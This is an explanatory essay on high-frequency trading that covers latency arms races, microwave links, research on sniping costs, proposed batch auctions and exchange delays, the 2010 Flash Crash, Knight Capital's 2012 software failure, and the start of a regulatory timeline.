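When profit depends on being faster than rivals, one firm's improvement gives the others a reason to match it. In the mid-2000s trading firms were moving their computers next to the exchanges' own. Within a few years they were renting space on radio towers across Ohio and Pennsylvania.

### Next to the matching engine

Light travels about 204 km through glass fibre in a millisecond. A message from an office 10 km away therefore takes about 50 microseconds (millionths of a second) to reach an exchange's matching engine, the computer that runs the order book. From a server 100 metres away, it takes about half a microsecond. Exchanges rented firms space for servers in their data centres, a service called colocation. They usually run the same length of cable to every customer, so nobody gains by renting the nearest rack.

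Firms that pay for colocation at an exchange can all react to its news at about the same moment. They still have to wait for news from other exchanges, and the most valuable news for share traders came from a futures exchange more than a thousand kilometres away.

### Chicago to New Jersey

The E-mini future on the S&P 500 trades on computers in Aurora, Illinois, near Chicago, while the main American share exchanges keep theirs in New Jersey. Share prices usually follow the future's price. The simplest way to profit from this is to trade SPY, a fund that tracks the same index and should move almost exactly with the future. The first firm in New Jersey to learn that the future's price has jumped can buy SPY at the old price.

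Nasdaq's computers in Carteret, New Jersey, are 1,179 km from Aurora in a straight line, so no signal can arrive sooner than this:

through air: 1,179 km ÷ 299,800 km per second = 3.9 milliseconds

through glass: 1,179 km ÷ 204,000 km per second = 5.8 milliseconds

In *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York* (2013), Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest traced how close trading firms came to these limits.

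| Route | Date | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Older fibre cables | Before August 2010 | 7.25 to 7.95 ms |
| Spread Networks fibre cable | August 2010 | 6.65 ms, later 6.55 ms |
| First 15 microwave networks | Licensed or applied for by September 2012 | 4.2 to 5.2 ms |
| Best microwave network they expected | Not yet built in 2012 | 4.03 ms |
| Light in a straight line through air | Physical limit | 3.93 ms |

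The delay for Spread's cable runs from downtown Chicago, which is about 60 km closer to New Jersey than Aurora is.

Older cables followed railway lines and went around mountains. According to *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Spread Networks dug a nearly straight route at an estimated cost of $300 million, cutting the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. One industry observer said anybody trading in both markets had to be on the line "or they're dead".

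In September 2010, a month after the cable opened, a company applied for the first licences for a microwave link between the same two areas. Microwaves travel through air, and a chain of towers can follow a straighter line than a cable. AT&T had already sent telephone calls and television between New York and Chicago over 34 microwave hops in 1949. Rain can interrupt the signal, and all fifteen new networks together could carry only about 3.4 gigabits a second, far less than fibre, but a trading firm needed to send only a few prices. In 2017 the telecoms company Zayo agreed to buy Spread Networks for $127 million, less than half of what the cable had reportedly cost.

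Licences are public in the United States, so Laughlin and colleagues could reconstruct each network tower by tower. They calculated its delay above the physical minimum as

extra delay = number of hops × delay in each radio + extra distance ÷ speed of light

and assumed 10 microseconds for each radio. Jefferson Microwave used 20 hops and a path 9 km longer than the straight line, which gives 200 + 30 = 230 microseconds.

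| Network | Hops | Extra distance | Extra delay | Building cost at $250,000 a hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB Services | 18 | 129 km | 0.61 ms | $4.5 million |
| Jefferson Microwave | 20 | 9 km | 0.23 ms | $5 million |
| Webline Holdings | 32 | 14 km | 0.37 ms | $8 million |
| SW Networks | 77 | 150 km | 1.27 ms | $19 million |

The slowest of the fifteen networks cost almost four times as much as the fastest, because every extra hop adds delay and expense. Firms were building in a hurry, and most planned their routes badly.

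The fifteen networks had 554 links in total, which at $250,000 each comes to about $139 million. Tower owners charged about $100 a month for each vertical foot of antenna, so a link with two eight-foot antennas cost $19,200 a year in rent. Laughlin and colleagues doubled the rent to allow for power and maintenance, and estimated a total cost of about $250 million over five years. Including the cost of Spread's cable, the industry spent more than $500 million to save about three milliseconds.

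These networks appeared in about two years, whereas exchanges had taken decades to move from trading floors to screens. A firm that wanted a microwave link needed licences and tower leases, but it did not need customers, exchanges or rivals to change how they worked.

### Reactions faster than light

A licence doesn't prove that a link works, so Laughlin and colleagues also looked for its effects in trading records. In data from 558 trading days between April 2010 and August 2012, they found every millisecond in which the E-mini's price changed. For each change, they counted the SPY shares added to or removed from Nasdaq's order book in each of the 30 milliseconds before and after it. On one ordinary day in February 2012, for example, in the seventh millisecond after the E-mini rose, offers shrank by about 400 shares on average and bids grew by about 400.

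The first reactions came seven to eight milliseconds after the news in spring 2010, and three to four milliseconds after it by August 2012. The dates fit the opening of Spread's cable and then of the microwave networks, but other things changed too. In January 2012 the futures exchange moved its customers' computers from downtown Chicago to Aurora, which may have saved up to half a millisecond for firms whose microwave links started there.

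From late 2011, some trades in New Jersey came less than 3.93 milliseconds after the price change in Chicago, too soon for any signal to have arrived. Programs may have predicted the change, for example from a growing imbalance between bids and offers in the future's order book. Firms may also have timed orders to reach both markets at once. Either way, firms could still sometimes get ahead of one another despite this physical limit.

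Laughlin and colleagues attributed about 20 billion SPY shares traded in this period to reactions to the E-mini future. The E-mini's smallest price move was worth 2.5 cents on a SPY share, so they put the total profit at about $500 million, roughly what the faster links had cost. The estimate is crude because it assumes that every one of those shares earned the full 2.5 cents.

### Chips, hollow cables and satellites

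By late 2013 the fastest round trip between the two areas took 8.5 milliseconds, when the physical minimum was 7.9. Firms had little left to gain there, so they put more effort into speeding up their own machines. On an ordinary computer, a price update passes through the network card and the operating system before a program can act on it, and the reply goes back the same way. This can take several microseconds.

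Trading firms therefore moved their simplest decisions onto field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits can be configured for a single task. These chips can read a message as it arrives, compare the price with a threshold and send an order in well under a microsecond. That leaves little time to calculate, so slower computers, some running machine-learning models, set the thresholds in advance.

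Some firms and network operators also turned to hollow-core fibre, in which light travels through air inside the cable. It saves about 16 microseconds over 10 km compared with glass, and it doesn't fail in the rain. Microwave towers can't cross an ocean, so on those routes firms have tested shortwave radio, which bounces off the upper atmosphere. In 2023 several of them asked the American communications regulator to make room for it permanently. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, mention plans for dedicated satellite links between North America, Europe and Asia, which the press reported in April 2021. They also found firms competing for property beside exchanges and for space on the exchanges' roofs.

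### The prize stays the same size

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), by the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim, studies the trade between the E-mini and SPY from 2005 to 2011. A profitable gap between the two prices typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and seven in 2011. The typical profit stayed at about 0.08 index points throughout, or $4 on a futures contract worth tens of thousands of dollars. About a thousand of these gaps appeared each day, together worth around $75 million a year, and their number rose and fell with market volatility.

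Competition in this trade shortened the time available to profit from a pricing mistake. It did not reduce the profit itself, although competition usually does.

The gaps exist because each security has its own order book, and somebody has to send a message to change the prices in it. However fast such a market is, one price will be out of date for a moment. Over an hour or a minute, the prices of SPY and the future moved almost perfectly together. Over ten milliseconds in 2011, the typical correlation between their changes was only 0.10, and over one millisecond it was 0.008. At 1:51:39.590 p.m. on 9 August 2011, for example, the future had just jumped by about 2.5 points and SPY hadn't yet moved.

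The $75 million comes from a single pair of securities over seven years. Budish, Cramton and Shim thought the total for all similar trades was in the billions, but called this a rough extrapolation.

### How investors pay for speed

In the earlier arithmetic, the market maker lost money to traders who knew more. In Budish, Cramton and Shim's model, it loses money even though every firm sees the same public news, such as a jump in the futures price, at the same instant. The firm quoting SPY tries to cancel its old offer, and every other fast firm tries to buy at the old price, which traders call sniping. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so only the first to arrive counts. With ten equally fast firms, the quoting firm loses nine races out of ten on average.

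Let R be the quoting firm's daily income from ordinary investors, P the total daily profit available from sniping, N the number of fast firms, and c each firm's daily spending on speed.

the quoting firm's profit = R − P × (N − 1)/N − c

each sniper's profit = P/N − c

Any firm can choose either job, so both must pay equally well, which happens only when R = P. New firms enter until nobody makes a profit, so P/N = c and P = N × c. Putting these together,

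rate of investor trades × half-spread = R = N × c

Here the half-spread is the distance from the middle price to the quote. Investors therefore fund everything that firms spend on speed through the spread they pay.

Suppose investors send 2,000 orders a day for 100 shares each, and public news moves the price by five cents 500 times a day. If the half-spread is one cent, investors pay $2,000 a day. Each piece of news lets a sniper make four cents a share, or $4 on 100 shares, so sniping is also worth $2,000 a day. If speed costs each firm $200 a day, the market can support ten firms, one quoting and nine sniping. Each sniper wins a tenth of the races and earns $200, which covers the cost of its speed. The quoting firm earns $2,000 from investors and loses $1,800 to snipers, which also leaves it $200 to cover that cost.

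If the price of a fast connection falls from $200 a day to $100, twenty firms race instead of ten, and investors still pay $2,000 a day. At the $200 price, the ten firms could each keep that money if they all gave up their fast connections. But any firm that kept its connection would then win almost every race, so each firm has a reason to keep its own.

The race also makes large orders more expensive. Suppose the quoting firm wants to offer a second 100 shares, but only one investor in four needs that many. Snipers will take the second 100 shares every time there is news, so to break even the firm has to price them 2.5 cents from the middle price instead of one cent.

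The model leaves out other reasons for a spread, such as private information and the risk of holding shares. It therefore shows that racing alone can produce a spread, but not how much of a real spread comes from racing.

### Measuring races in London

Ordinary exchange data can't be used to answer that question because they record only the orders that changed the book. If six firms try to buy a stale offer, the data include one trade and no record of the other five attempts. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill used the London Stock Exchange's full message records, which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority obtained with its legal powers. These records include the exchange's replies to firms whose orders or cancellations arrived too late.

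The records cover the 350 largest British companies on 43 trading days between August and October 2015 and contain about 2.2 billion messages. The exchange timestamped each message on arrival to a tenth of a microsecond. Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when two or more participants acted on the same stock, at the same price and on the same side of the market, at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed.

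A typical stock among the 100 largest had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by only 5 to 10 microseconds, so the 16 microseconds that 10 km of hollow-core cable saves would have been enough to change the result. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange after the first loser's, but small random delays inside the exchange reversed the order.

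Races accounted for about 22% of the trading volume in these stocks. A win was worth about £2 on average, a little over half of the smallest price step. About a fifth of races had lost money one second later. At £2 each, 537 races a day in a single stock come to just over £1,000.

Six firms won 82% of the races and accounted for 87% of the losses. They did about 80% of the sniping in races but supplied only 42% of the quotes that snipers hit, and the rest came from other participants. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) reports critics' worry that high-frequency trading is unfair to investors who can't afford fast connections. The London records partly support this worry, although the slower participants whose quotes were hit include professional trading firms as well as investors.

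Aquilina and colleagues estimate that a rule change that stopped the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%. An investor buying £1 million of shares paid a little over £300 in spread, so the saving would be about £50. They estimate that races were worth about £60 million a year in Britain and, if other countries' share markets were similar, about $5 billion a year worldwide. The worldwide estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending mostly on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. It is much less certain than the count of races because it applies nine weeks of data from one exchange to markets with different rules. It also leaves out futures, bonds, currencies and options.

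*Liquid speed* (2019) reports that bursts of messages go together with larger losses for firms that quote prices, as the model predicts.

### The trading firms' reply

Bill Harts, who ran the lobby group Modern Markets Initiative, said in 2016 that widespread latency arbitrage was "a myth". The London records make this hard to defend, but they do support the weaker claim that it adds only a tiny cost to each trade. Aquilina and colleagues write that ordinary households saving for retirement need not worry about it.

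A better reply is that fast firms save investors more than they cost them. *Rationalizing Latency Competition in High-Frequency Trading* (2024), a defence by the trading firm Headlands Tech, cites a Bank of Canada finding that existing firms narrow their best spreads by about 0.8 basis points when a high-frequency firm that mainly posts quotes enters a market. It also cites a markets regulator's view that investment in trading technology lowers costs for everybody.

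That finding compares a market with more fast firms to one with fewer, under the same rules. Budish, Cramton and Shim accept that automated quoting is useful but object to rules that make firms compete on microseconds, so the finding and their objection can both be right. Aquilina and colleagues also believe that computers lowered trading costs, mostly in the early years of the shift to automated trading, before delays fell to microseconds.

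Another argument for speed, made in *When Finance Meets Physics* (2014), is that rapid reactions to news help prices reflect it sooner, though the paper acknowledges an arms race between the companies that sell the links. When SPY took 97 milliseconds to catch up with the futures price, some people traded at outdated prices, which faster machines would have prevented. It is much harder to see who benefits when a price changes 10 microseconds sooner.

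A theoretical paper whose conclusion Hedge Fund Alpha reproduces argues that firms may even spend too little on speed. Every trade needs one party to post a quote and another to accept it, and each benefits when the other watches the market more closely. If trading a second sooner is always worth the same, this benefit mostly outweighs the waste of racing. If each further gain in speed is worth less than the last, an arms race becomes much more likely. The second assumption seems far more plausible for investors at London's speeds, since most of them couldn't detect a delay of a millisecond.

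### Auctions every tenth of a second

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second without showing them, then match them at a single price. A firm that is 10 microseconds faster than its rivals would benefit only from news that arrives in the last 10 microseconds of each interval, or one ten-thousandth of the time.

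Auctions also make snipers compete on price. In the earlier example, suppose the offer is $40.01 and news raises the share's value to $40.05. In continuous trading, the first sniper buys at $40.01. In an auction, a bid of $40.01 loses to a bid of $40.02, and ten firms that all know the value will push the price close to $40.05. The quoting firm sells at about the right price, so it no longer has to charge investors for the risk of being slow.

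The proposal has been hard to test because a batch market would behave differently among continuous markets than if every market ran in batches. A firm that bought in an auction and wanted to sell the same risk elsewhere would have to wait to learn whether its first order had been filled. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders every five seconds for years but switched to continuous trading in March 2020. Cboe has run short auctions in European shares since 2015, alongside its continuous markets.

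### Delays on purpose

Some exchanges have tried to slow orders down instead. IEX, a New York exchange, sends orders through 38 miles of coiled fibre, which helps delay them by 350 microseconds. The delay works because IEX can reprice certain orders without waiting, so when prices change on other exchanges, it can move those orders before the snipers' orders arrive. A delay that applied to everybody wouldn't change who wins a race, since cancellations and snipers' orders would be equally late.

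Aquilina and colleagues list five exchanges that proposed delays between 2015 and 2019. The SEC approved IEX as an exchange in 2016, and in 2019 the CFTC allowed ICE to delay by three milliseconds any gold or silver futures order that would trade against an existing quote. In 2020 the SEC rejected a similar plan from Cboe for one of its share exchanges. The plan would have delayed incoming orders by up to four milliseconds while still letting firms cancel their quotes immediately.

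Delays like Cboe's would protect market makers best, but they would also let market makers back out of trades with investors. Suppose a fund sends orders to several exchanges at once. A market maker on the slow exchange could see the fund's purchases elsewhere and cancel its offer before the fund's order got through the delay, so its quote would be less reliable than it looked. Trading firms that profit from speed raised this objection, but a pension fund could reasonably raise it too.

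### Exchanges that sell speed

Budish, Lee and Shim (2024), in *Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, explain why exchanges may not offer batch auctions even if auctions would save investors money. Competition keeps trading fees low, so exchanges make their money by selling speed, through colocation and fast data. The first exchange to run auctions might take customers from the others, but they could copy it, and then nobody would need to buy speed from any of them. Because an exchange can expect to lose income if auctions succeed, the current design survives even though investors would prefer auctions.

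In the 1980s the members who owned the floors voted against screen trading for a similar reason. Outside shareholders now own the large exchanges, so members can no longer veto changes, but the exchanges still have an interest in the existing system. This argument comes from a model, though, and exchanges also had ordinary reasons for caution, such as having to persuade brokers to rewrite their software for one unusual market.

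In 2025 the SEC approved IEX's plan to open an options exchange with a 350-microsecond delay, and Citadel Securities sued to overturn the approval. The SEC's proposal to repeal Rule 611, its order protection rule, could matter more. The rule protects only quotes that an order can reach immediately, and in 2016 the SEC decided that a delay of less than a millisecond still counted as immediate. Repealing the rule would remove this reason for exchanges to avoid longer delays or auctions. But it would also leave brokers free to ignore an exchange's prices, which could hurt a small exchange with an unfamiliar design more than the freedom to experiment would help it.

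## 2010 and after: the Flash Crash, Knight Capital and later accidents

In the Flash Crash, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% in under five minutes and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. Two years later Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of American share trading, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of a software fault. Knight paid for most of its own mistake, while many of the people who lost money in the Flash Crash had done nothing unusual. Firms have less reason to prevent accidents when the losses fall on other people than when they will bear the losses themselves.

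### 6 May 2010

Prices had been falling all day because investors were worried about Greek government debt. By mid-afternoon, traders had withdrawn more than half the value of the buy orders waiting in the E-mini order book that morning. A mutual fund group then decided to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against a further fall. The regulators did not name the seller, but Mother Jones (2010) identified it as Waddell & Reed Financial of Kansas.

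The group used an execution algorithm set to sell at a target rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The group had once taken more than five hours to sell a similar amount, partly by hand and taking price into account, but this time the sale took about twenty minutes. The sequence below comes mainly from the CFTC and SEC's joint staff report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

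| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling. High-frequency firms, other market makers and arbitrage traders buy. |
| 2:41 | High-frequency firms now hold about 3,300 contracts more than they have sold, and begin to sell them. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | These firms sell about 2,000 contracts, and the E-mini falls by about 3%. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | They trade more than 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, but add only about 200 to their holdings. |
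| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts of buy orders remain, less than 1% of the morning's level. The exchange's software stops trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the E-mini starts to recover. |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds take place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back where it was before the drop. |

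Tying sales to volume made the program sell faster when the fast firms passed contracts among themselves. Suppose other traders exchange 20,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands k times before the next minute. The program's sales per minute, S, then settle at

S = 0.09 × (20,000 + k × S)

If each contract the program sells changes hands once, it sells about 2,000 contracts a minute. If each changes hands five times, it sells about 3,300 a minute, with no new buyers. If each changes hands more than eleven times, the selling rate keeps rising until the order is finished. The real program sold about 35,000 contracts in the thirteen minutes before the trading pause, an average of about 2,700 a minute.

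The exchange's software stopped trading because the next trades would have moved the price by more than six index points. For five seconds traders could enter and cancel orders but not trade. The market then reopened with a single-price auction, much like those Budish, Cramton and Shim later proposed for ordinary trading. Five seconds is too short for people to judge whether a price makes sense, so the recovery probably depended on programs that resumed buying once the price stopped moving.

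Individual shares had no such pause, and many kept falling while the E-mini recovered. Many market makers' programs had stopped quoting when prices moved too far, as designed. Dealers who normally filled small investors' orders themselves sent them to the exchanges instead. Many of these were stop-loss orders, instructions to sell if a price falls below a set level. With no real bids left, some orders met "stub quotes", placeholder prices that market makers posted to meet a duty to quote, not expecting anyone to accept them. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, briefly fell from about $40 to one cent.

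### What the fast accounts did

The best evidence on the high-frequency firms comes from *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, who used confidential records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour to find those that bought and sold all day without building up a position. An account that traded 10,000 contracts a day qualified if it typically finished within 500 contracts of where it started and, during the day, stayed within about 50 of its closing position. They called the 16 most active of these accounts high-frequency traders and the others market makers. They classified both groups using the three days before the crash, so an account that traded differently on 6 May stayed in its group.

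Although high-frequency traders' share of volume fell from 34% on the earlier days to 29% on 6 May, total volume more than doubled, so they traded at least two thirds more contracts. But their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers' never exceeded 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 contracts more than long-term buyers bought. Other traders bought most of the difference, probably while selling shares. This carried the selling into the stock market.

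Kirilenko and colleagues then compared each group's purchases with price changes second by second. The high-frequency accounts tended to buy during seconds when the price was rising and sell when it was falling, while market makers did the opposite. During the crash, market makers changed their pattern but the high-frequency accounts did not.

This finding counts against the idea that the fast programs panicked. It is less reassuring than it sounds, because they normally sold into a falling market. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. The abstract of the published version omits this judgement and reports only that the trading pattern stayed the same.

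The records also cover only completed trades, so they don't show how many bids the fast firms cancelled. A market maker that withdraws its quotes may do more harm than one that sells 2,000 contracts. The records exclude trading in individual shares, where the most extreme prices occurred.

### Other explanations and the case against Navinder Sarao

CME Group, which runs the E-mini market, objected that the fund group's order was a tiny part of the day's trading, and at 75,000 contracts it was under 2% of the volume. But the order's effect depended on how fast the group sold compared with how much others were willing to buy, and by 2:45 there were very few buyers.

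Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the fund group's program never sent orders that would trade immediately, so it could not have driven the price down. Kirilenko and colleagues counter with a study by Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who examined the group's trades and found that half of its orders were market orders, which do trade immediately. Menkveld and Yueshen also argue that the usual link between the E-mini and SPY may have broken down, which would have left the E-mini without the arbitrage traders who normally bring in buyers from the stock market. A team including the economist Maureen O'Hara found signs that, hours before the crash, trading was already unusually one-sided.

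In April 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. His program kept large sell orders a few price steps above the best offer and moved them whenever the price moved, so they almost never traded. Anyone watching the order book would have thought a lot of selling was coming. Posting orders with the intention of cancelling them is called spoofing, and it is illegal in American futures markets. According to the CFTC, on 6 May 2010 Sarao's orders were worth $170 million to $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of the sell orders in the book.

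Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but his plea doesn't settle whether he caused the crash. The CFTC claimed only that he had contributed to the imbalance between sell and buy orders. He had used similar methods on many other days without a crash, and he switched off his main program about five minutes before the E-mini reached its low. Grundfest, Laughlin and Eric Aldrich later concluded that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash.

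The fund group's sale into a thinning market remains the best-supported trigger, and Sarao's orders may have made the market look worse than it was. The trades at one cent had a different cause. Many firms had separately decided, for sensible reasons, that their programs should stop quoting when prices looked wrong.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight's accident is easier to explain because all the faulty software belonged to one firm. The account below comes from the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

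Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges until a counter showed that the whole amount had been filled. The router also contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test Power Peg again. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending orders for as long as it ran, even if the customer's order had already been filled.

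In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could use a New York Stock Exchange programme for individual investors' orders. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg, an old function that Knight meant to delete at the same time. Technicians installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but one of them missed one of the router's eight servers. The flag now switched on the new code on seven servers, but it still switched on Power Peg on the eighth.

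From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, a Knight system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". The messages weren't designed as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, 212 customer orders reached the faulty code. Over the next 45 minutes or so, the router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed $3.15 billion of others it had sold short.

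Part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it could not pass that information to the router. The unexplained trades collected in an account with a position limit of $2 million. By the end the account's positions were more than 3,000 times that size, but the limit could not block an order. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen that displayed no limits, gave no alarms and lagged behind in heavy trading.

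The technicians searched for the fault while the router was still trading. They guessed that the new code was to blame and removed it from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers then began running Power Peg too.

Knight lost $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The loss pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). A group of investors rescued Knight within days with $400 million, and in July 2013 it merged with Getco, the high-frequency market maker. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in the first case under its 2010 market access rule.

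### How much haste had to do with it

The SEC approved the New York Stock Exchange's programme on 3 July 2012, and trading under it began 29 days later. Brokers that wanted to take part from the first day had to write, test and install their code in that time. Knight could have waited, but its customers would have had a reason to send their orders to a rival that was ready. Knight began installing the code on the Friday before the Wednesday launch. The deadline may help explain why nobody checked the eighth server, although the SEC did not find that Knight had rushed.

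Most of the other failings were much older. Knight had left Power Peg on its servers for nine years and had broken the program's counter seven years before the accident. The team responsible for the router had no written procedure for installing code, though other teams at Knight did. In October 2011 another part of the firm had traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but did not check whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

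Speed doesn't explain the missing safeguards very well either. Although a firm in a race might skip checking orders to save a few microseconds, Knight's router mostly handled customers' orders, and comparing the number of shares bought with the number the customer wanted is a trivial calculation. Knight already had software that stopped certain strategies of one of its own trading groups when losses passed a limit, but it had not put a similar control on the router.

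Competition may still have contributed more gradually. Deleting unused code earns nothing, and customers can't see whether a broker has done it, so a firm under pressure to cut costs will tend to put it off. Knight did so for years without bad consequences. This would explain the neglect better than a 29-day deadline, but the SEC's findings don't show why Knight's managers made these choices.

### Later accidents

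| Date | What happened | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|
| August 2013 | Goldman Sachs's software sends about 16,000 mispriced options orders in under an hour | Goldman lost $38 million; exchanges cancelled many of the trades |
| October 2014 | The yield on ten-year US Treasury bonds falls by 0.16 percentage points and returns within twelve minutes | Traders who bought near the peak in bond prices |
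| August 2015 | Exchanges halt trading in American shares and funds nearly 1,300 times in a morning | People who sold funds for less than the shares inside them were worth |
| October 2016 | The pound falls about 9% against the dollar in early Asian trading and soon recovers most of it | Traders who sold near the low |
| May 2022 | A Citigroup trader in London sends out a vastly oversized order | Citigroup, and investors across Europe |
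| June 2024 | Faulty price limits halt dozens of stocks, and Berkshire Hathaway appears to fall by more than 99% | Investors whose trades the New York Stock Exchange cancelled |
| November 2025 | A cooling failure at the data centre in Aurora stops CME Group's futures trading for about ten hours | Anyone who needed to trade |

Staff from five American agencies studied the sharp move in Treasuries for nine months and found no single cause. Firms trading their own money by computer did more than half of the trading in the most active Treasury markets, and trading never stopped.

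A Citigroup trader who wanted to sell $58 million of shares mistakenly typed that figure into the box for the number of units, which created an order worth $444 billion. A warning window with hundreds of messages appeared, but the trader could dismiss it without scrolling down to read them all. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the order, and the other $189 billion went to an execution algorithm designed to sell through the day. It sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order, about fifteen minutes after the mistake. Sweden's main share index fell by about 8% at one point. Because the algorithm sold gradually, there was time to stop it, as there had not been with Knight's router.

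### The comparison with October 1987

American shares fell much further on 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost 22.6% and people still made most of the trades. A presidential task force under the banker Nicholas Brady put much of the blame on portfolio insurance, a strategy in which funds tried to limit their losses by selling index futures as the market fell. Computers calculated how much to sell, and brokers shouted the orders in the Chicago pit.

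In 1987 the funds sold more because the price had fallen, and in 2010 the program sold more because volume had risen. Both kept selling under a simple rule that took no account of whether anybody wanted to buy. Having people in the market did not guarantee buyers in 1987 either. Many Nasdaq dealers stopped answering their telephones, and orders reached the New York Stock Exchange faster than the printers at the specialists' posts could print them.

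The Dow took almost two years to regain its earlier level after the 1987 crash, which suggests that part of that fall reflected a real change in what investors thought shares were worth. The 2010 Flash Crash reflected no such change. An investor who did not trade that afternoon lost little, while one who had left a stop-loss order with a broker might have sold at an extremely low price before hearing that anything was wrong. Automation seems to have shortened both the fall and the recovery, and it left people almost no time to step in.

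Regulators have not become much faster at explaining crashes. The CFTC (1988) issued an interim report on stock index futures three weeks after the 1987 crash and a final one in January 1988, after three and a half months. In 2010, by the dates in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, regulators published preliminary findings in twelve days but took nearly five months to publish a fuller account. The charges against Sarao came more than four years later.

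### Who paid

Mistaken trades mostly move money from one trader to another. When Knight's router bought shares at inflated prices, the sellers gained, so much of the $460 million Knight lost went to other traders. Investors who were buying the same stocks also lost, because they paid too much. In 75 stocks, Knight did more than a fifth of the trading and helped to move the price by more than 5%. In 37 of those, it did more than half of the trading, and the price moved by more than 10%.

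After a trading accident, exchanges decide who bears some of the losses by choosing which trades to cancel. After the Flash Crash they cancelled trades at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 p.m. price. A customer whose $40 share sold for $15 got it back, while one whose share sold for $17 lost $23. Cancelling trades also hurts people who traded in good faith. Somebody who bought a share at $15 and quickly resold it at $30 lost the share when the purchase was cancelled, but still had to deliver one, which by then cost $40. After Knight's accident the exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, so Knight paid for nearly everything else. Knight's loss gave other firms a stronger reason to check their software than its $12 million fine did.

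No single firm caused the Flash Crash with an error like Knight's, so the crash did not offer the same lesson. A market maker that stopped quoting at 2:45 protected itself, while those who needed to sell lost money. Its owner would probably make the same choice again. This is why regulators responded with rules such as pauses for individual stocks, and why some writers on AI treat the crash as a warning.

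Nobody seems to publish a reliable count of such accidents. In a 2013 paper, Neil Johnson and colleagues found 18,520 very brief crashes and spikes in American shares between 2006 and early 2011, or about fourteen a day across the whole market. They counted every case in which a price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction, by more than 0.8% in total, within a second and a half. Many were probably single orders that took every offer at one exchange, so the count is weak evidence about faulty programs.

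Errors that harm only the firm that makes them are even harder to count. Knight's $7.5 million loss in 2011 appears in the SEC's findings because the firm had a much larger accident ten months later. No software error in American share trading since then is publicly known to have cost a firm as much in one day as Knight's 2012 accident, and the disorder of August 2015 was milder than the Flash Crash. Large accidents may have become rarer, but there have been too few to tell a real improvement from luck.

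## 2010 to 2026: how fast regulators responded to automated trading

Five weeks after the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American exchanges began to pause trading in large companies' shares when prices moved too fast. Regulators also wanted a single record of every order so that they could explain the next crash sooner, but getting one took fourteen years. Most other rules on automated trading took longer than the pauses but less time than the record, and one never took effect.

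| Rule | Practice common by | Proposed | Adopted | Working | Proposal to working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide trading halts | 1987 | January 1988 | October 1988 | October 1988 | 9 months |
| Market access rule (15c3-5) | 2009 | January 2010 | November 2010 | July 2011 | 18 months |
| Pauses in single stocks | 2007 | May 2010 | June 2010 | June 2010 | Under 4 weeks |
| Consolidated audit trail | 2007 | May 2010 | July 2012 | July 2024 | 14 years |
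| Limit up-limit down bands | 2007 | April 2011 | May 2012 | April 2013 | 2 years |
| EU rules on algorithms (MiFID II) | 2008 | October 2011 | May 2014 | January 2018 | 6 years |
| Regulation SCI | 2007 | March 2013 | November 2014 | November 2015 | 2 years 8 months |
| Regulation AT | 2003 | November 2015 | Never | Withdrawn June 2020 | Never |

The second column is a rough judgement. For American shares, it mostly uses 2007, when Regulation NMS took effect and trading was spreading across many linked markets. For futures, it uses 2003, when electronic trading overtook pit trading at the Chicago Board of Trade.

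### Stopping the market

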